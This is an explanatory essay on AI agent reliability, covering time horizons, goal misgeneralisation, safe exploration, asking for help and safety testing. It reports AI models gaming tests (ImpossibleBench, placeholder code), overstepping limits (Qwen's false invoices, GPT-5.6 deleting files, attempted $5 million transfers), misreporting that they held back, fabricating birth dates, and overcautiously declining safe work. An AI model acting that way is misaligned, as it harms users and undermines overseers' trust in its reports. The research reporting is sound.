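Hamilton (2026) then tested a more flexible version on newer METR data, with an extra number k that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

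S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task continues. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model tested, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and a value of about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this had convinced him the constant rate was probably wrong.

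The table shows what this means for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% |
| Chance of completing a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with a 99% chance of success | about 9 minutes | about 31 seconds |

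A falling failure rate therefore helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones that have to go right. It may not mean that agents become more careful as they work. An agent that can't do some kinds of task at all will fail them whether they are short or long. This makes its success rate lower on short tasks, and slower to decline on longer ones, than Ord's original model predicts. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it always failed a third of the tasks.

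The data aren't enough to determine how long agents can work at 99% reliability. METR's log-logistic curve fits about as well as Hamilton's curve, but according to Ord, it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. At that ratio, the 31 seconds in the table would become about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks had broken tests that rejected correct work, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

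Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure. The version of METR's test introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The results also depend on the analysis, as correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, March 2026).

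In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant failure rate and about two minutes with k = 0.6. Hamilton's analysis is older than Astra, so k may have changed.

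These horizons were mostly measured on tasks that a program can check. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent could therefore have a horizon of a week for programming and a much shorter one for work that depends on judgment.

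### When the world differs from training

All these figures describe how an agent did under the conditions of a particular test. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions an agent learned in and those it now faces, and it can lower the agent's success rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

Sometimes the only change is how often each kind of situation occurs, and this alone can lower an agent's average success rate. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds on 98% of ordinary trips and 30% of unusual ones, such as those with a blocked corridor. If 5% of trips in testing are unusual, its average success rate is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 95%. In a busier building where 30% of trips are unusual, the average falls to about 78%.

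In other cases, the new building contains something the robot has never dealt with. The robot can then fail in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

A robot may lack knowledge it needs. For example, if it has never seen a revolving door, it may not know how to get through one. It can explore, look for information or ask someone, but only if it recognises that it doesn't know.

Its world model may also be wrong. If the ground floor was always called 1 in its training buildings but is called 0 in the new one, the robot will take the lift to the wrong floor. This kind of error is harder to notice, because the robot has an answer and no reason to ask for help. To catch it, the robot has to compare its predictions with what happens, for example by reading the sign when the lift doors open.

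Finally, the robot may have learned the wrong goal. If every recipient during training sat at the reception desk, "take the parcel to its recipient" and "take the parcel to reception" would always have produced the same result. In a building where people sit elsewhere, the robot might navigate perfectly, open every door and still leave all the parcels at reception. Better navigation wouldn't fix this problem, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skill in the new conditions but uses it to pursue an unintended goal.

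### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels all come from one generator. The character has to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin, which in the normal game is always at the far right of the level. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for getting the coin.

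The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in every training level, running to the end had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin, so training had favoured neither goal.

Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate. In an unfamiliar environment, designers may not realise that two things have always occurred together until one occurs without the other.

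In another of the team's experiments, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so it was always worth picking up a key. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need, because they had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

Language models can show similar behaviour when they write code. In most programming exercises, passing the tests and doing what the user asked go together, like the end of the level and the coin. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini changed some tests to contradict the written task. A model could then pass only by ignoring the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, although the prompt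 told it to follow the written task and stop if the tests were wrong.

More strictly worded prompts greatly reduced the cheating in some of the experiments, which suggests that the models often could do the right thing but didn't reliably put it first. We can't be sure that the cause was the same as in CoinRun, because OpenAI has not published enough detail about how it trained GPT-5. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, but the behaviour has not disappeared. In 2026, some agents put empty placeholders into Bun, which removed the compiler's error messages without producing working functions.

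### Adding surprises on purpose

A benchmark with fixed rules can't show how an agent reacts when the rules change. In 2019, DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme to test this, called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Some teams invented changes to familiar environments, and others built agents without knowing what those changes would be. The environments included Monopoly, a version of Minecraft, a copy of Angry Birds and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

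An agent first played the normal game for a number of rounds. Then, without warning, the game changed permanently. For example, the cart became heavier or a rule of Monopoly changed. In *ARC-AGI-3*, by contrast, an agent knows from the start that it has to work out the rules.

The evaluators scored detection and adaptation separately. An agent scored well on detection if it reported the change soon after it happened and not before. To measure adaptation, the evaluators compared how well agents played before and after the change. In some trials they told the agent when the change had occurred, so that they could test adaptation even in agents that were slow to detect it.

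Detecting a change involves a trade-off between speed and false alarms. Suppose a robot normally fails 10% of its attempts, fails 50% after a change, and raises an alarm after a set number of failures in a row. If it fails each attempt with probability q, the average wait for an alarm is 1/q + 1/q² attempts when the alarm requires two failures in a row, and 1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³ when it requires three. Requiring three failures instead of two therefore increases the average wait for a false alarm from 110 attempts to 1,110, but it also increases the average time to detect a change from 6 attempts to 14.

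| Alarm after | Average wait for a false alarm when nothing has changed | Average wait for an alarm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in a row | 110 attempts | 6 attempts |
| 3 failures in a row | 1,110 attempts | 14 attempts |

Waiting for the third failure cuts false alarms by about 90% but more than doubles the time the robot keeps acting on wrong assumptions. A better detector would also use data on how each attempt went. If a familiar door takes twice the usual force to open, something may have changed even though the robot got through.

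An agent that notices a change still has to work out how to respond. In CartPole, the pole may fall sooner because it is shorter, because the cart is heavier and moves less with each push, or because gravity is stronger, and each cause requires different movements. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Wiktor Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plans with equations for the cart's motion and compares their predictions with what it observes. If the difference becomes too large, the agent tries small changes to quantities such as mass and length until the equations match the observations again, then plans with the corrected equations.

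The agent adapted to such changes very quickly, and people could read from its equations what change it had inferred. But it could adapt only to changes that its equations could represent. If someone switched on a fan and the equations had no term for wind, the agent might detect a change but wrongly attribute it to the cart's mass. Detecting the change would still be useful if the agent then stopped or called a person.

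An agent can adapt to a change without detecting it. A walking robot that constantly corrects its balance may cross a soft carpet without detecting that the floor has changed. Some changes, such as a new colour on the walls, don't matter, so an agent that raised an alarm at every change would raise many needless ones.

Rabanser and colleagues ran a mild form of the same kind of test by changing tool names and data formats, and most models handled those changes well. The results therefore don't show how an agent would cope with a change in what a tool does. For example, if a cancellation command began to charge a fee, an old plan could be wrong even though every message still looked normal.

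### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Real markets are unpredictable even when testers add no surprises. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test published in December 2026, three leading models each thought up and ran five real businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser, email and a way to take payments. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

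All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Average result | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. An agent that did nothing would have lost no money and beaten all three models, so the ranking isn't a good measure of business skill.

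The losses are not strong evidence of incompetence either. Many businesses run by people also lose money in their first three days, and Andon Labs had no human group for comparison. The purchase rate is more useful evidence. Of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. With the same clicks and average price, a 4% rate would have brought in roughly $940 more. If the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil, that would nearly have covered the five businesses' total loss of $1,013.

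The models also reacted differently when sign-up forms asked for a date of birth. Gemini twice made one up, while Claude refused to enter a false one. It is less clear how independently the models worked. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra requested it 21 times and that Gemini completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. With only five businesses per model, each based on a different idea, the trial can't separate reliability from luck.

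In an earlier trial with looser rules, agents did more harm. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and telling them to "make as much money as possible". They earned nothing. When email providers blocked the sales messages of one model, Qwen 3.8, it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The company cancelled the invoices immediately. Unlike the CoinRun agent's reward, which was correct, Qwen's instruction left out an important requirement, that the money be earned honestly.

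Three days is also too short to see how an agent copes when a market shifts or an early decision has consequences months later. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests this by having agents run a simulated start-up for 500 days in a changing market that they can only partly observe.

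## Learning when mistakes cannot be undone

Some mistakes can be undone. A simulated start-up that goes bankrupt can restart from day 1, and Bottleneck Labs could cancel the invoices that Qwen sent to strangers. After an irreversible mistake, the agent can no longer reach results it could have reached before. A robot that drives off a pier can't apply what it learned, and an agent that deletes the only copy of its data can't recover it by being more careful later.

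Most methods of learning by trial and error assume *ergodicity*, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other with the right actions, so every mistake can be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

### Two unmarked doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two identical doors, one leading to a room with everything it needs and the other to something that destroys it. If the agent opens the left door with probability p, it is destroyed with probability p when the left door is fatal and 1 − p when the right door is. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no rule for choosing can guarantee better than even odds of survival.

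Practice doesn't help an agent choose between a door to a good room and a fatal one. An agent that faces a box with four buttons can use a wrong press to rule out a button, but an agent that opens the fatal door learns of its mistake too late to use that knowledge. It could stay outside, but then it never gets what is in the good room. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the wrong choice leads to low rewards forever.

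The agent can find out which door is safe, without trying either, by asking one question of somebody who knows. If such answers are right 99% of the time, the risk falls from 50% to 1%. Other information would also help, such as a warning sign that the agent learned to read elsewhere. The problem is unsolvable only for an agent that starts with no knowledge and can learn only by acting.

### Why trying everything ends badly

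Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general result. It concerns agents that are sure to do as well as possible eventually, whatever environment they are in. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value V of a policy is the expected average of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less. V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position. The theorem makes three assumptions:

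- The agent has to cope with every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These include environments with traps, and nobody resets the agent.
- The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In each of these environments, the gap V* − V shrinks to zero over time with probability 1.
- The actual environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. Perfect rewards may occur now and then, but not almost all the time.

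The conclusion is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops encountering recognisable situations where a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some minimum probability.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent either is destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable machine in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself. A robot might lose that ability if somebody locked it in a padded room, for example. The theorem also applies to other events, such as the agent setting fire to its owner's house.

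The proof relies on an environment the agent can't rule out. Suppose each press of a red button has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, and the agent gives up on the button after 50 presses. Another possible environment behaves the same way for the first 50 presses but gives perfect rewards forever after the 51st. The agent's experience fits both environments, so it would give up in the second one too. Its value there would stay below the best possible value of 1, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

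The same argument applies after any number of presses, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep pressing the button forever. Its chance of surviving n presses is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 presses and 0.7% after 500.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that agents whose gap only has to shrink to zero on average are either destroyed or stop having regular opportunities to destroy themselves.

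This result is striking because asymptotic optimality is a modest aim. It compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a pit it can't leave counts as optimal if it does as well as possible inside the pit.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't establish when the harm will happen, so a machine with a working life of ten years might be retired long before then. It also doesn't cover an agent with good reason to dismiss some possibilities from the start. For example, an agent that knows enough about buttons to rule out paradise on the 51st press can stop pressing.

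It also does not cover an agent with a weaker aim, such as doing well according to its present beliefs. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although he could not rule it out and might have been missing a great deal.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with numbers. A familiar action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. It gives a 25% chance to the date being today. Each later reward counts for 90% of the one before. If the agent tries the second action once at the start, its expected value is

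0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is better than the 0.5 it gets from never trying. But if the action fails at step 100, the agent's belief that it will never work rises to 102/103, and the value of another attempt is at most 0.455. The agent then stops trying. If the action would have started to pay at step 200, the agent misses out for ever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. It has still made a sensible decision. An agent that can stop exploring in this way isn't bound to come to harm, but it is only as safe as its beliefs are accurate.

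### Limiting the average harm

One way to make a learning agent more careful is to give it a cost c for harmful results as well as a reward r. The agent then has to

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that might happen and d is the limit people set. Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*.

The limit applies to an average, so the agent may deliberately take risks. Suppose a robot can use a safe path with a reward of 1 or a ledge with an average reward of 2 and a 5% chance of a fall. Each fall counts as 1, and the limit d is an average of 0.01 per trip. The best policy within the limit takes the ledge on one trip in five, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If a fall destroys the robot, a fleet of 1,000 robots making one trip each will lose about ten and still be within the limit.

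Learning adds further risk because the robot can calculate this policy only if it knows how often the ledge causes falls. Without another source of information, it has to find out by walking along the ledge, so even a limit of zero doesn't protect it until it knows which path is dangerous.

Some algorithms stay within an initially unknown limit while they learn, but they need a safe starting point. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two of them. Both assume that the agent already knows a policy that satisfies the limit with room to spare, that it can observe how much each action counts toward the limit, and that something resets it periodically. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot arm in a laboratory, but they leave much less of the environment unknown.

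### Blocking dangerous actions

A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that it classes as unsafe. The agent can explore freely among the remaining actions. Runtime assurance goes further and takes control away from the agent.

The shield needs a model of the danger to determine which actions to block. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where a is its maximum deceleration. At 20 m/s on a dry road, where a is 8 m/s², that is 25 metres. A shield that blocks only actions leading to a crash within the next second would act too late, because a car 24 metres from a wall is more than a second away from it but can no longer stop in time. The shield therefore has to predict further ahead and make the car brake earlier. On a wet road, where a is 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres, so a shield that uses the dry-road value would brake too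 late to avoid the wall.

Software agents can use a similar check. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a fixed program that examines shell commands (text instructions to a computer) before they run. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. At those rates, if 5% of an agent's commands are invalid, about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. The program's simplest parts, which look for bad syntax and missing programs, caught half of all errors with no false alarms. But a command that deletes the wrong folder can be valid, so catching it requires knowing which files matter.

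A person could block dangerous actions instead. Cohen and colleagues think this is a good solution if the person can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes very little with the agent. In a complex environment, however, people may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because they would never think of it, so they might not recognise the danger when the agent attempts it.

### Staying where return is possible

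Moldovan and Abbeel instead define safety as keeping the ability to return, so the agent may explore only where it can expect to get back. This approach doesn't require a list of dangers. Finding all the policies that meet this condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm therefore searches a smaller set of policies that are guaranteed to be safe, and may miss better ones. In a test on Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods.

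A later simulation shows why an agent needs to consider both the danger of each step and whether it can get back safely. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a rover explores a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill and a crater, and estimates which slopes are safe from its measurements so far. When it checked both the step and the way back, the rover covered more than 80% of the area it could reach safely and stayed out of the crater. When it didn't check the way back, it soon got stuck at a point with no safe path to its next target. When it checked only the way back, it classified the whole area as reachable, including places that were unsafe.

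This rule keeps an agent out of some traps, but it forbids useful actions that the agent can't reverse. A rover could never enter a crater it can't climb out of, even if the crater was the reason for the mission. An office agent could never send an email. An agent in front of the two doors would have to stay outside, because it can't tell which one lets it return. The agent also has to predict, before it moves, whether it can get back, so a wrong prediction can still strand it.

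### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn a lot from watching, it usually lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, it chooses the action that looks best given its current beliefs. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. They also prove that the probability of letting the mentor choose falls to zero, because Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn.

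Mentee was tested in a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than three asymptotically optimal agents and its mentor, and it handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe, because it can still destroy itself through a false belief when it acts alone.

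Plaut, Zhu and Russell study the risk of catastrophe directly. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has a probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never gets to see. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake at each step has a 61% chance of avoiding one over 500 steps. The aim is for the agent's chance of avoiding such mistakes over the whole run to approach its mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls to zero.

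The agent can't ask about every situation, so it has to apply old answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that what is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

Here L measures how quickly an answer becomes unreliable as the situation changes. If L is 0.01 and two situations are 0.5 apart, reusing one situation's answer in the other changes the chance of safety by at most half a percentage point.

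Their first result is negative. If the agent asks the mentor for help on an ever smaller share of steps, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is because the right action may change back and forth between many narrow ranges of situations, and an answer for one range does not help the agent in the next, so it has to guess in most of them.

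The positive result therefore needs another assumption, that the mentor follows a rule from a known family simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One example is "brake if the obstacle is closer than a certain distance", where the agent has to learn only the distance. In the version Plaut and colleagues published in 2025, the agent works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of candidate rules, with more weight on those that have agreed with the mentor, and uses them to propose an action.
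2. It looks for a similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If there is none within a set distance, it asks and does what the mentor does. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, and lowers the weight of rules that would have given a different answer.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the test of similarity limits the damage from each one.

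### How often the agent has to ask

The share of steps on which an agent needs help can fall because it meets fewer unfamiliar situations over time. Suppose only a robot's position in a 100-metre corridor matters, and the robot asks for help whenever it is more than a metre from every place where it has asked before. After about 100 questions, every position is within a metre of one of those places, so the robot can walk the corridor a million times without asking again. However, a longer run gives small errors more chances to cause a catastrophe, so the robot has to use a threshold shorter than a metre. The total number of questions therefore rises with the length of the run, but more slowly than the number of steps.

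In the 2025 result, the expected number of questions is at most a constant times

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Dividing by T gives a share of T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows this share when the constant is 1.

| Quantities describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, 10,000 steps | Share of steps with a question, 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
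| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 66% | 43% |

In the first row, the total number of questions still rises from 1,000 to a million. With ten quantities, the agent needs about four million times as many steps to halve the share. A camera image contains thousands of quantities, so the bound gives almost no guarantee for a robot that uses raw images. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that giving the agent data beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions.

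The 2025 paper also shows that such an agent can earn nearly as much reward per step as its mentor, without resets. It compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. An agent that opens the wrong door therefore scores very badly, although it could still count as asymptotically optimal. This strongly supports the idea that agents can learn safely in unknown environments, but only with human input during the task, on a falling share of steps.

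### When help is wrong, late or missing

These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be careless too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a dangerous application if no reliable mentor exists for it.

The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. An office agent can usually wait until the next morning. But if a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation and respond, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 100 metres in that time, so asking the driver for help is safe only if the car can already slow down or stop on its own.

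Sometimes nobody is watching the agent, for example when experienced Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval. People may also start approving requests without reading them if an agent asks too often. In its account of trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes the difficulty as finding a balance between "pausing too often and not often enough".

The hardest condition to meet is that the agent must notice when a situation is unfamiliar. The proofs assume that it measures the distance between situations perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar situations, and acting alone in one is fatal one time in five. Each unfamiliar situation then has a 1% chance of being fatal, and the agent has a 13% chance of surviving 200 of them.

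Similarity also depends on how the agent describes a situation. On an X-ray, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry about the same risk. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description based on size alone will make two very different cases look alike. The delivery robot that takes the lift to the wrong floor has the same problem, because nothing about the lift looks unusual. An agent's stated confidence isn't a dependable substitute for similarity, since even the most accurate agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested could barely tell its successes from its failures.

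*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites proposals for holding an agent back from dangerous new actions, based on the uncertainty that even an ideal learner would have about its environment. These proposals are meant for machines far more capable than people.

### Whether language-model agents stop or ask

In current agents, a language model decides whether to act, look further or ask based on its general training, its instructions and what it has seen, rather than by running Plaut and colleagues' algorithm. It can get this wrong in ordinary use. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it had full access to a computer without a sandbox. The model had tried to change a setting for temporary files and wiped the user's home folder instead. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and said it was extremely rare, but its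 documentation describes the model taking destructive actions instead of asking.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of restraint with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user wants. The other differs in one detail, such as a missing tool or contradictory instructions, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

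Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do but only 59.1% of those they should not. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when the user only wanted information. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

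Some agents raised a problem only after acting. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the attempts where they should have held back, agents acted and then claimed to have held back. This was the rarest kind of failure, but it misleads the user about what happened. Among failures where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% happened after the agent had seen the evidence, so better detection alone would not have prevented these.

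Newer models do better when they can see the evidence. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents irreversible tasks, such as cancelling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva. In most tests, two reservations matched the name, and the researchers varied what the search showed. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

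| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of the two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search count included a second reservation, the newest models always looked it up and then never cancelled either one. Most earlier agents cancelled the one they could see. But the note made the newest models hold back just as much when only one reservation existed, so their caution also kept them from doing some work that was safe.

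In the last row, the agent faces something like the two doors. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a search gives the same result whether one or two reservations match, no agent can act less often before asking when there are two. The remedy is a better search tool. In a simulated shop, when the search first returned another customer with the same name and postcode, earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. When the tool also checked the customer's street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode.

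An instruction to do only what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' rate in the third row from 54% to 9%, but it also made them act less often when only one reservation existed. When the action was made reversible, agents that had held back acted more often, which is reasonable if somebody can correct a mistake. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the second reservation in at most half of the runs in which they acted, so the user might not have known there was anything to undo.

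An agent also has to notice when a harmless-looking step will remove a later option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests this with 60 small puzzles about time travel. In one, a dance can go ahead only if a dragon's head was loaded onto a van. The agent may travel back once to load it, but cannot change anything it has already seen. If it looks at a photo that shows the head left behind, it can no longer load the head. The agent should leave the photo alone, because looking cuts its chance of success from 100% to 30%.

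In the puzzles with such a trap, DeepSeek Flash read the dangerous record in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. Sonnet succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with 91% for the best possible policy. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no side effects. They also seemed to understand the rule, because they usually gave up on the blocked change or said it would fail after they had read the record.

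These three models made a third to a half fewer mistakes when the rules included a one-sentence reminder that reading a record can make some changes impossible. Repeating the reminder under every record cut mistakes to between 1% and 6% of attempts, even though it didn't identify the dangerous record. The models still read the records they needed. Developers could attach a similar reminder to every tool that deletes data, sends messages or makes payments, without knowing in advance which use will go wrong. But they would need to test whether it works as well outside a puzzle.

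OpenAI reports that, in realistic computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised payments or deleting data. A lower rate helps most when somebody can undo the damage, because even a rare mistake may be unacceptable if nobody can.

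## How much testing a safety-critical system needs

Safety-critical software needs much more evidence behind it than an office agent does, because it must fail far less often and its maker has to show this before people depend on it. Suppose an office agent makes a bad mistake in one task out of 1,000. Someone who gives it five tasks a day will see such a mistake about once every 200 days, correct it and probably keep using the agent. They can find out whether it is good enough through a few months of ordinary use. If a car's braking software failed dangerously once in 1,000 uses, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each brake 100 times a day would have about 100 dangerous failures a day.

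### What a clean record proves

Assume that each trial of a system fails with the same probability p and that trials don't affect one another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

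p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system is safe enough, since that probability also depends on what we knew about the system before the test.

By this standard, the robot that succeeded in all 25 real trials of moving a grocery item could still fail about 11% of the time. (The rule gives 12% because it slightly overestimates the limit for small n.) A shop might accept that risk if a failure only means a dropped tin, but a hospital couldn't accept it from a surgical robot.

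In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as American drivers. The table adds an office task and a common target for aircraft.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 bad mistake per 100 office tasks | 300 tasks |
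| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. A safer fleet would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

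### Why testing can't reach the aviation target

A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need about 340 years to complete three billion hours. In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways to shorten such testing and rejected them all in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system just met that target, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

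One shortcut is to keep fixing bugs and predict from the trend how reliable the program will become. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

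One way to make software more reliable is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Even a 100-year test would have a 92% chance of missing joint failures that happen once every ten million hours on average. Agents that check one another's work may also make the same mistakes, especially if they run on the same language model.

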